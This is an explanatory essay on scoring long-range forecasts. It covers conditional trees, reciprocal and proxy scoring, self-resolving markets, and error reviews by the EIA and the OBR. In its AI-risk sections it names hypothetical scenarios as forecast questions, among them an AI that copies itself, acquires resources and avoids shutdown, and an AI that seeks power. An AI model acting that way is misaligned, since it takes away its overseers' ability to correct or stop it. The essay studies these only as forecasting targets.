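If a model is on sale by 2028, the forecast should rise to 21/42, or 50%. If not, it should fall to 9/58, or about 16%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new forecasts average 30%, which is the current forecast. The two must match, because an analyst who expected the news to raise the forecast on average should have raised it already.

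Without the indicator, the analyst's expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. With it, the expected score is

0.42 × (0.50 × 0.50) + 0.58 × (0.155 × 0.845) ≈ 0.181

The improvement is modest because even good news raises the forecast only to 50%. An indicator helps more if the distant event cannot happen without it. Suppose the battery cannot dominate by 2038 unless a large factory opens by 2028, and such a factory has a 40% chance of opening even if the battery will not dominate. If no factory opens by then, the forecast falls to zero. Before the news, the expected Brier score of the updated forecast is 0.145. The size of Waymo's fleet in late 2020 was this kind of indicator for the driverless-car forecast.

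### The untested connection

At the end of 2028, the agency can score the analyst's 42% forecast that a model would be on sale, but not the 70% and 30% estimates that determine how far the distant forecast should move. A colleague might think that early sales are unrelated to what happens by 2038, and so give the indicator a 42% chance either way. Both would receive the same score in 2028, although the analyst would revise the distant forecast and the colleague would leave it at 30%.

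If the colleague is right and the indicator is worthless, the revision worsens the analyst's expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.239. This loss is exactly as large as the gain from relying on a good indicator. An analyst who thinks the two views equally likely should move only half as far, to 40% or 23%.

The agency could check the connection against past technologies by counting how often early sales came before widespread use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 24 technologies that spread widely and 24 that did not. Reference classes for new technologies are rarely that large.

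### Clusters of related questions

Several indicators can reveal more than a single indicator can. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to combine forecasting with scenario planning, in which planners describe several possible futures and prepare for each. The planners write a cluster of questions that can be answered early and whose answers should differ between the futures. Forecasters then give probabilities, and the planners watch which future the answers fit best. For the battery, the futures might be that it dominates, that it sells only in expensive cars, or that carmakers give up on it. The questions might cover factory openings, prices and warranty claims.

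Suppose the analyst adds a second indicator with the same 70% and 30% chances, related to the first only through the distant event. Seeing both would raise the forecast from 30% to 70%, seeing neither would lower it to 7%, and seeing only one would leave it at 30%. The expected Brier score falls to 0.157. But if both indicators depend on one carmaker's decision, the second adds no information, and the forecast after seeing both should still be 50%. An analyst who treats related indicators as separate evidence will become overconfident.

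Breaking up a question can also expose disagreements that identical forecasts hide. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will be a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers. News that the state would survive would move the first person to 90% and the second only to 20%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one, and suggests that forecasters borrow someone else's breakdown and fill in their own probabilities.

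### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts with a distant question and branches at each nearer event, with a forecast for the distant question at the end of every branch. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how the Forecasting Research Institute used this method to find early signs of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. They proceeded as follows:

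1. Interviewers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts and three superforecasters, and first asked for the probability of extinction.
2. Each interviewee listed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that had at least a 10% chance and that would greatly change this probability. The interviewee then chose the best one and gave a new probability assuming it happened.
3. The interviewee repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070.
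4. Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.
5. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. The researchers used both to draw up a shortlist.
6. The superforecasters and 11 experts then forecast the shortlisted questions more carefully. For each, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened.

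The researchers ranked the questions by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer could be expected to remove. For a probability p, they measured uncertainty as

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is highest at 50% and zero when p is 0 or 100%. If an event has probability c, the share of uncertainty removed is

1 − [c × H(forecast if it happens) + (1 − c) × H(forecast if it does not)] / H(current forecast)

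The battery indicator would remove about 11%. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the battery forecast from 30% to 90% would remove only about 1%, so dramatic but very unlikely events rank low.

Forecasters do not need to state what they would believe if an event did not happen, because their forecasts with and without the event, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to their current forecast. Some participants' answers broke this rule at first. For example, a 50% chance of an indicator appearing and a 30% chance of extinction if it does imply at least a 15% chance of extinction, so a forecaster who gives those two numbers cannot consistently put extinction at 10%.

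| Event | Deadline | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
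| Experts think pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| No capable AI shows good evidence of being aligned, or safe in its aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question was already popular on forecasting websites. The superforecasters found the tree questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular website questions with similar deadlines. With so few people, however, one person's opinion can decide a ranking. The top question for 2030 would remove 25% of one superforecaster's uncertainty but only about 0.5% of the others', on average. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of the extinction risk this person estimated came from scenarios in which the event happened.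 The early screening was also unreliable, since a question that the researchers had picked at random from the low-ranked ones came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

The ranking measures how much people expect to learn from each indicator, so an indicator can rank first because forecasters are wrong about its connection to extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Even the earliest questions had a horizon of about seven years, so an agency that wants feedback within three years would have to add nearer ones.

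Seven superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four indicators. If all four events happened, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. Between the main survey in July 2023 and this one in early 2024, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the indicators had reached its deadline by then, so other news, or the exercise of thinking through the combinations, had moved them more than most of the chosen indicators were expected to.

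In August 2024 the institute published four of the indicators as a series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with conditional pairs. A conditional pair is two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming that an earlier event happens and the other that it does not. Metaculus gives the example of a pair of forecasts about the future of Alphabet, Google's owner, based on whether Bing had at least 5% of the search market in March 2024. Only the forecast whose condition came true can be scored against the outcome, and for the extinction question scoring could take until 2100.

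### Indicators that stop being informative

An indicator can lose its connection to the distant event after a forecaster chooses it, and benchmarks are especially prone to this. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of doing most of an accountant's work by 2038, and chooses a score of 90% on an accounting exam as the indicator. The forecaster puts the chance of AI reaching that score within two years at 70% if AI is on course to do the work and 30% if it is not. If developers then train their models on similar exams, those chances might rise to 95% and 90%. Reaching the score should now raise the forecast only from 30% to 31%, but a forecaster who keeps the old estimates will raise it to 50%.

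A benchmark also stops being useful once it saturates (most models score close to the maximum). A rise from 97% to 98% may reflect errors in the test more than better models. The forecaster can switch to a harder test, but switching after a disappointing result makes it easy to explain that result away. Setting the conditions for a switch in advance reduces this risk. A harder test does not help if the problem is that test scores don't reflect performance on real work.

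Other indicators are uninformative from the start because all sides expect the same result. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it to forecast near-term events. The median concerned participant gave a 65% chance to a milestone in AI coding by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 70%. If the milestone were reached, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would only shift from 50% to 52% in favour of the sceptics.

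The groups disagreed much more about whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If there were such a finding, the same observer should put 96% of their trust in the concerned group's near-term judgement. If there were not, trust in that group should fall only to 43%, because both groups thought the finding unlikely. Neither result would directly show who was right about 2100.

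Looking for tests on which everyone can make a prediction may also lead people away from their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this risk in research on consciousness, where rival theories explain such different things that a test that applies to all of them may concern only a side issue.

### Bets agreed in advance

People learn little from even a good indicator if they can reinterpret it afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on bets before seeing the evidence. Their example is a dispute over forecasting world politics decades ahead. Sceptics think it is futile, while "meliorists" think some subjects are predictable.

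The two schools would design a study together and state how likely they consider each possible result. Suppose sceptics give a 10% chance that experts will beat non-experts by more than 0.3 standard deviations on forecasts over 25 years ahead, and meliorists give a 50% chance. An observer who found the schools equally credible would become 83% confident in the meliorists if experts did win by that margin, and 64% confident in the sceptics if they did not. Each school would also say beforehand how far each result would change its mind, because people can accept a result and still deny that it should affect their opinion.

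The rules are meant to make excuses harder. Each side must first describe the other's position in terms the other accepts, and both must limit their objections to a study they helped to design. Each side can also nominate difficult questions for the other, to avoid a biased set.

Reviewers would then grade both schools on scorecards named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. The two grades are "Threat Deflection", how forcefully a school dismisses unwelcome findings, and "Generativity", whether it responds with new ideas that researchers can test. Meliorists might explain experts' poor forecasts of border changes by saying that political science is less developed than nuclear engineering. That would deflect the threat, but they could still earn a high grade for generativity by predicting where experts should do better. A school that went back on its bet without offering a testable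 reason would fail both grades.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grades are partly subjective, and their article proposes the system without testing it. Betting on near events also doesn't test how those events are connected to distant ones, although it does force people to state what they think the connection is.

### How far views moved on AI risk

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views on AI risk. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when results are less likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme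 short-range ones. This pattern fits the idea that feedback delay harms judgement, but it is not a clean test, because someone could reasonably expect little danger from AI soon and a great deal later.

Rosenberg and colleagues made a more focused attempt in April and May 2023. They brought together 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to discuss whether AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80.

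| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

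The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would reduce their disagreement. One of the best questions was about an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%. The groups also disagreed about timing. Their median probabilities of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100.

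The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree strongly probably have no single question that would settle the matter, since otherwise they would already disagree less. There can be such a question if they disagree about whether a nearer event will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who gives extinction a 1% chance and another who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it does not. Once they learn whether the growth has happened, they will almost agree. The real participants disagreed mainly about what would follow from near events, so learning whether those events happened could do much less to settle their argument.

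For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it respected would change their minds by 2030. For instance, if alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%. Expert opinion is a convenient indicator because experts may notice evidence that others miss. But if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, the whole group can be slow to respond to the evidence.

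Researchers in other fields report more changes in belief after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are self-reported, and many of the changes were refinements of a theory rather than adoptions of the opponent's view.

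Most of the AI-risk questions resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts then and comparing the actual changes in their forecasts with the changes they had predicted. This would show whether people revise their beliefs as they said they would, but not whether they are right about what the near-term events mean for 2100.

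## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Indicators and agreed bets provide feedback on near events but leave the distant forecast itself unscored. Several methods score that forecast immediately by comparing it with something other than the event, usually other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores when outcomes come too slowly. Forecasters scored this way may report whatever they expect others to say, so each method depends on assumptions under which they still score best by stating what they believe.

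### Predicting another team's forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two teams that do not communicate. Each member predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared gap between the prediction and the actual median grows. If the other team's median for the battery question is 30%, a member who says 40% has a squared gap of 0.01 and one who says 60% has a squared gap of 0.09. The organiser can calculate both as soon as the forecasts are in.

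Members cannot see the other team's forecasts, so their best guide to those forecasts is usually their own reading of the evidence. This holds if everyone knows that some forecasters will work hard in good faith, and if they expect careful people to reach about the same answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate the first condition with three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If they know that one of them always does the modelling, they can win only by all answering 500 million.

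The second condition fails when the teams are known to disagree. In the debate on AI risk, a concerned participant whose prize depended on matching the sceptics would do best to report the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

Forecasters may also ignore evidence they think the other team has missed. Large teams that share their findings reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

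The researchers tested the method in early June 2021 by asking 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to one of three rules for awarding prizes. The table gives errors in standard deviations, relative to the average of the group with random prizes. Lower numbers are better.

| Who won the prizes | Participants | Median error of central forecasts | Median error across the whole range |
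|---|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Randomly chosen participants | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes. It did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, but both rules clearly led to more accurate forecasts than random prizes did. The promise of a reciprocal score can therefore make people take more care. But the forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, and the superforecasters' central forecasts were more accurate than those of any of the three groups. Predicting the superforecasters' answers was therefore much the same task as predicting the truth, which may not be the case over ten years.

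In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted in summer 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much various policies would reduce the number. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe what those policies would have done, but the forecasts of total deaths can now be checked. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

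A forecaster who exactly matched a median of 280,000 deaths would have earned the full prize but missed the 2020 total by almost 100,000. That total was within the forecasters' typical 90% range, so the miss alone is not evidence of overconfidence. The method also did not always produce honest answers, as seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

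### Scoring against a crowd estimate

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with an immediate estimate of the event's probability, called a proxy. If a forecaster says y and the proxy is z, the penalty is (y − z)². Before seeing the proxy, the forecaster expects a penalty of

(y − average of z)² + variance of z

and can influence only the first term. Honest reporting therefore pays if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true probability. If forecasters expect it to be 15 points too high, they do best by adding 15 points to their own forecasts.

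The researchers built their proxy by making the crowd's average forecast, m, more extreme:

z = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

Making an average forecast more extreme, for example by moving it from 70% to 84%, helps when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads, and two people each see a different toss in private. If both tosses are heads, each person will give the next toss a 68% chance of heads, but someone who knew about both would give it 76%. If the two people had seen the same toss, 68% would be correct and a more extreme forecast would be overconfident.

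Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. They took pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and tried to identify the better one from 30 of those questions. They were right an estimated 73% of the time using proxy scores, compared with 82% using scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores worked slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because a single outcome depends so much on luck.

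An organisation could use this method to get a rough ranking of its forecasters within days. But the questions in the test closed within about ten months, and a crowd may be much less accurate about events decades away. The test also did not examine whether people forecast honestly when they know they will be scored this way.

### Correcting for other forecasters' errors

An unbiased proxy is hard to guarantee. Surrogate scoring instead uses an unreliable yes-or-no answer as a stand-in for the outcome and corrects for its errors. Let a be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the event happens, and b the chance that it is "yes" when the event does not happen. If a forecast would score S₁ when the event happens and S₀ when it does not, the corrected score is

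[(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b) if the stand-in is "yes"

[(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b) if it is "no"

Suppose both error rates are 20% and a forecaster gives the event a 70% chance, so S₁ is 0.09 and S₀ is 0.49. The corrected scores are about −0.04 and 0.62. If the event happens, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages 0.09. If it does not happen, the average is 0.49. The average score is therefore the same as if the organiser knew the outcome, although any single score may be far off.

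Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, take the stand-in from another forecaster chosen at random. If that person says 70%, the stand-in has a 70% chance of being "yes". They estimate its error rates from how often one, two or three forecasters' stand-ins are all "yes" on the same question, across many questions. With enough questions and forecasters, nobody can then expect to gain by being dishonest, even if others are. This result requires four assumptions:

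- The questions are similar to one another.
- Each forecaster follows the same reporting strategy on every question.
- The organiser knows whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen.
- Forecasters' evidence is independent once the outcome is given, so they do not share mistakes.

Technology forecasters probably violate the last assumption, because they read the same reports and extend the same trends.

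The researchers tested surrogate scoring on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers. In nine, surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with true Brier scores. About 40% of the people in the top tenth by surrogate score were also in the true top tenth. The surrogate scores understated people's errors by around a fifth, perhaps because people made some of the same mistakes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scoring to assess forecasts about scientific claims, including some that might never be retested. Without the answers, the project's organisers could not confirm that they had found the best experts.

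### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people earn money by moving the price towards the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does not need an outcome. Participants make forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every forecast there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a participant moves the forecast from p to q and the last forecast is r, the participant earns

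r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 30% to 40% earns about 0.07 points if the final forecast is 50%, and loses about 0.07 points if it is 20%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, which discourages copying.

The last few participants receive a flat fee, because they might otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier participants can expect later ones to bring enough new evidence to outweigh a false forecast, so honest reporting pays as long as the others are honest too. The proof assumes that enough informed people take part, and that participants are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market with real participants, and they consider such tests the most important next step.

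Paying traders in an ordinary market according to its final price is riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a share is worth. Researchers once settled a market this way when the studies it covered took too long, but the traders had expected the actual results to decide their payments, so this did not really test the method.

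### Consistency checks

Forecasters' own answers can reveal errors without any comparison with other people. If someone gives the probability that an event will happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, the numbers must not fall, because anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. With a constant yearly chance f, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

At 2% a year, this gives about 10% over 5 years, 18% over 10 and 40% over 25.

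Forecasts contradict each other if the probability that an event will happen by a deadline falls as the deadline gets later. They need not follow the formula, however, because the yearly chance can change. A forecaster who gives 10%, 18% and 20% for successively later deadlines implies that the chance drops from about 2% a year to less than 0.2% after the tenth year. The forecaster may have a good reason, such as a planned ban on the technology, but may also have given little thought to the later years.

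*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists other rules that an organiser can apply to AI forecasters, and they apply equally to people:

- The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.
- If one event guarantees another, it cannot be the more likely of the two.
- The probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does.

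Forecasts that break the rules of probability always score worse than some set of forecasts that follows them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a battery factory will open and a 60% chance that it won't. The two Brier scores will add up to 0.52 whether or not the factory opens. Changing both forecasts to 50% would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case. The organiser can be sure of this improvement years before the outcome is known, but it is small.

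AI forecasters are easy to check for consistency because they can answer thousands of related questions separately, while people may remember their earlier answers and adjust later ones to match. There is some evidence that consistency and accuracy improve together. When researchers trained a small language model on open-ended forecasting questions, its accuracy and calibration became competitive with those of much larger models, and its long-term forecasts became much more consistent. But a more consistent forecaster is not always more accurate. Someone who gives a technology a 5% chance of arriving each year will put its chance of arriving within 5, 10 and 25 years at 23%, 40% and 72%. Those forecasts are consistent, but if the true chance is 1% a year, they are all far too high.

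### When the whole panel is too optimistic

Suppose two teams forecast 100 technological milestones, of which 30 will be reached by the deadline. For simplicity, each forecaster assigns one probability to all 100 milestones. Both teams rely on the same optimistic company announcements, and each team's median forecast is 60%. The table shows how five members of one team would score.

| Member | Stated probability | Squared gap from the other team's median | Brier score once the forecasts come due |
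|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Slightly less optimistic | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| Slightly more optimistic | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.33 |
| Careless | 95% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Well calibrated | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Reciprocal scoring gives the careless member a poor score, but it scores the well-calibrated member almost as badly. The typical member gets a perfect score for a probability twice as high as it should be. If members treat the score as feedback, the well-calibrated member will learn to say 60%. Proxy scoring could increase the bias, because its formula would turn a crowd average of 60% into 69%. In a self-resolving market, the last forecaster would probably share the bias.

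Surrogate scoring can detect when forecasters agree only because they all give the same answer to every question, but not when they agree because they share a mistaken theory. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that if everyone says "yes" to everything, the estimated error rates indicate that the answers contain no information, and everyone scores zero. Suppose instead that a panel follows one mistaken theory and is certain that the same 40 milestones out of 100 will be reached and the other 60 won't. The method then estimates error rates of zero and gives everyone a perfect score. If only 20 of the 40 are reached, and none of the other 60, the true Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 the panel would have scored by forecasting the base rate of 20% every time.

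Groups can also share a pessimistic error. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. The squared gap between these medians is only 0.004, so each group would have looked accurate when scored against the other. AI did win gold, so both medians were far too low, with Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts.

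Comparing forecasters with one another can expose noise and carelessness, and consistency checks can expose incoherence. Neither can reveal a bias that the whole panel shares, and rewarding agreement may entrench it. To find such a bias, an organisation needs outcomes, either from older forecasts that have resolved or from similar questions with shorter horizons.

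## Running a long-range forecasting programme with regular reviews

An institution can learn from outcomes only if it compares them with its original forecasts and shows the errors to the people making the next forecasts. The US energy statistics agency and the British budget forecaster have done this for years and published their errors by forecast horizon. The reviews have led to many changes in their models, but it is unclear whether those changes have improved their long-range forecasts.

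### What to record and who should grade it

Each question needs wording that a stranger could apply ten years later. In Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts, one from 1972 predicted a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million in 2000, which is easy to check. Another, from 1964, predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases, which could mean a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Exact wording can still fail if the statistics change. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but graders found only two sources, one of which counted people aged 15 and older. The energy agency in the earlier examples should therefore name a source for battery prices, a backup source, and a judge who will decide the outcome if both sources disappear.

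The judge should not be one of the forecasters, and should read each question before anyone answers it. Kott and Perconti needed 637 assessments to grade 81 vague forecasts about military technology. The judges' scores ranged from 0.3 to 1 for the forecast that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that judges may have interpreted the same forecast differently.

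The record of each forecast should contain the probability or range, the date, the model version and a few sentences of reasoning, so that a successor can tell whether the forecast came true for the expected reason. The institution also has to grade forecasts whose outcomes were unsurprising. If 90 of 100 events given a 90% chance happen, a reviewer who examines only the ten that didn't will wrongly conclude that the staff are overconfident. An analyst who takes over a subject should see all the earlier forecasts and their errors before making a new one.

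### US energy projections since 1994

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an annual outlook for energy production, use and prices. After every second edition, it has usually published a review comparing past projections with results. The table shows some of the errors from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). Spread is the standard deviation of the percentage errors, and horizons start from the first projected year, which is usually the year before publication.

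| Quantity | Share of projections that were too high | Spread at 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 81% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Electricity sales | 71% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Crude oil production | 32% | 6% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Coal use | 80% | 5% | 21% | 41% | 62% |
| Solar generation | 20% | 12% | 12% | 6% | – |

Errors mostly grow with horizon, though much faster for coal than for total energy use. The solar row looks like an exception because projections can have a small spread even when their errors are large. For example, three projections that are 88%, 90% and 92% too low have a spread of only two points. Most of EIA's solar projections were too low, and the average error was 46%. Only a few early editions have reached the longest horizons.

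Some of this bias is deliberate. EIA's main projections assume that current laws stay in force and that tax credits end on schedule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar power several times, so the projections for both were too low. Feedback cannot remove this error while EIA keeps the assumption. EIA could also record what its staff expect to happen, including likely changes in the law, so that reviewers could grade their judgement separately.

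In EIA's tables, the average error for economic growth over the six years from the first projected year fell from about 1.1 percentage points a year in editions up to 2008 to 0.6 points in the editions from 2009 to 2017. Part of this improvement is due to the 2008–2009 recession, which fell within the six years covered by each edition from 2004 to 2008. Without those five editions, the earlier average is 0.9 points. EIA buys its growth projections from an outside company, so any learning may have happened at that company.

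The agency's oil price forecasts did not improve in this way. The 2003 edition's forecast for 2007 was 59% too low, while the 2012 edition's forecast for 2016 was more than three times the actual price. An analyst who responded to the first error by adjusting the agency's later forecasts upward would have made the second error worse.

The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the tables of percentage errors with charts of selected trends. EIA released a larger data file at the same time, so outsiders can still calculate the errors. EIA has not set a date for the next review.

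### Yearly reviews of British budget forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. In an early review, the OBR could grade only the first year of its forecasts. It now grades forecasts made one, two and five years ahead. It usually chooses forecasts for the most recent year with data, because it expects recent errors to be the most useful for the next forecast (OBR, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*).

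According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25. The two-year forecast was £66 billion too low and the one-year forecast £65 billion too low, so an extra year of information hardly helped. The forecasts assume unchanged policy, and part of the error came from the government's decisions to spend more. For the five-year comparison, the main report uses a scenario from July 2020 instead of the official March forecast, which the OBR completed before it understood the scale of the pandemic. The OBR evaluates the March forecast in a supplementary table. Institutions should set rules for such substitutions in advance, because once they know the outcome, it is tempting to choose the more flattering forecast.

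The OBR underestimated annual economic growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, but overestimated it by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead, according to figures from its 2025 review quoted by MNI, a financial news service. Its forecasts were therefore more optimistic at longer horizons. Outside forecasters also underestimated growth one year ahead, by 0.5 points, and overestimated it five years ahead, by 0.6 points, so political pressure is unlikely to be the main cause of this pattern.

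This review may have influenced later forecasts. Schomberg wrote for Reuters that it raised the prospect of a downgrade, and quoted an economist who recalled that an earlier review had foreshadowed the OBR's large downgrade of 2017. In November 2025 the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lowered the forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. The OBR attributed the cut to a study of past productivity and its likely drivers. The cut is less than half the average five-year error in growth, but that error includes the effects of the pandemic, so lowering the forecast by the full error might have been too much.

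Other changes were more technical. The OBR underestimated how long inflation would last after the 2022 rise in energy prices, so it revised its equations for wages and some prices. It is also reviewing its insurance tax forecasts, which have usually been too low. Correcting an equation helps because the correction remains after the economist who made it leaves.

It is hard to say whether the reviews have reduced errors. In answer to a parliamentary question, HM Treasury said that the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, but this could equally be due to the change of forecaster. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that forecasts of borrowing remained particularly optimistic during the 2010s (*Chancellors’ responses to economic news*). The OBR's average errors since 2010 combine early and late forecasts, so they cannot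 show a trend.

### Panels, websites and audits

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month about the future of AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *AI for Science*, 2025). The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and researchers at policy institutes.

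Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who has changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that it may also help to identify which experts respond best to new evidence. One-off surveys cannot show either because the respondents differ each time. A panel loses some of this advantage if members drop out. Suppose 40 of 100 experts expect a milestone by 2035, and 20 of the other 60 leave. The share expecting it by then rises from 40% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times avoids mistaking dropout for a change in opinion.

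The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the opening survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The project is due to last only three years (Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*), so someone will have to preserve the answers for more than a decade after it ends. The institute also had to revise its first report after readers noticed that it had misframed a question that depended on predicting other people's judgements. Publishing the exact wording of questions makes such mistakes easier to catch.

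Open Philanthropy plans to keep making long-range probability forecasts about its own work so that it can eventually judge how accurate they are. Many of its staff have spent several hours on calibration training, but it can only learn whether the training helps with ten-year forecasts by comparing those forecasts with outcomes.

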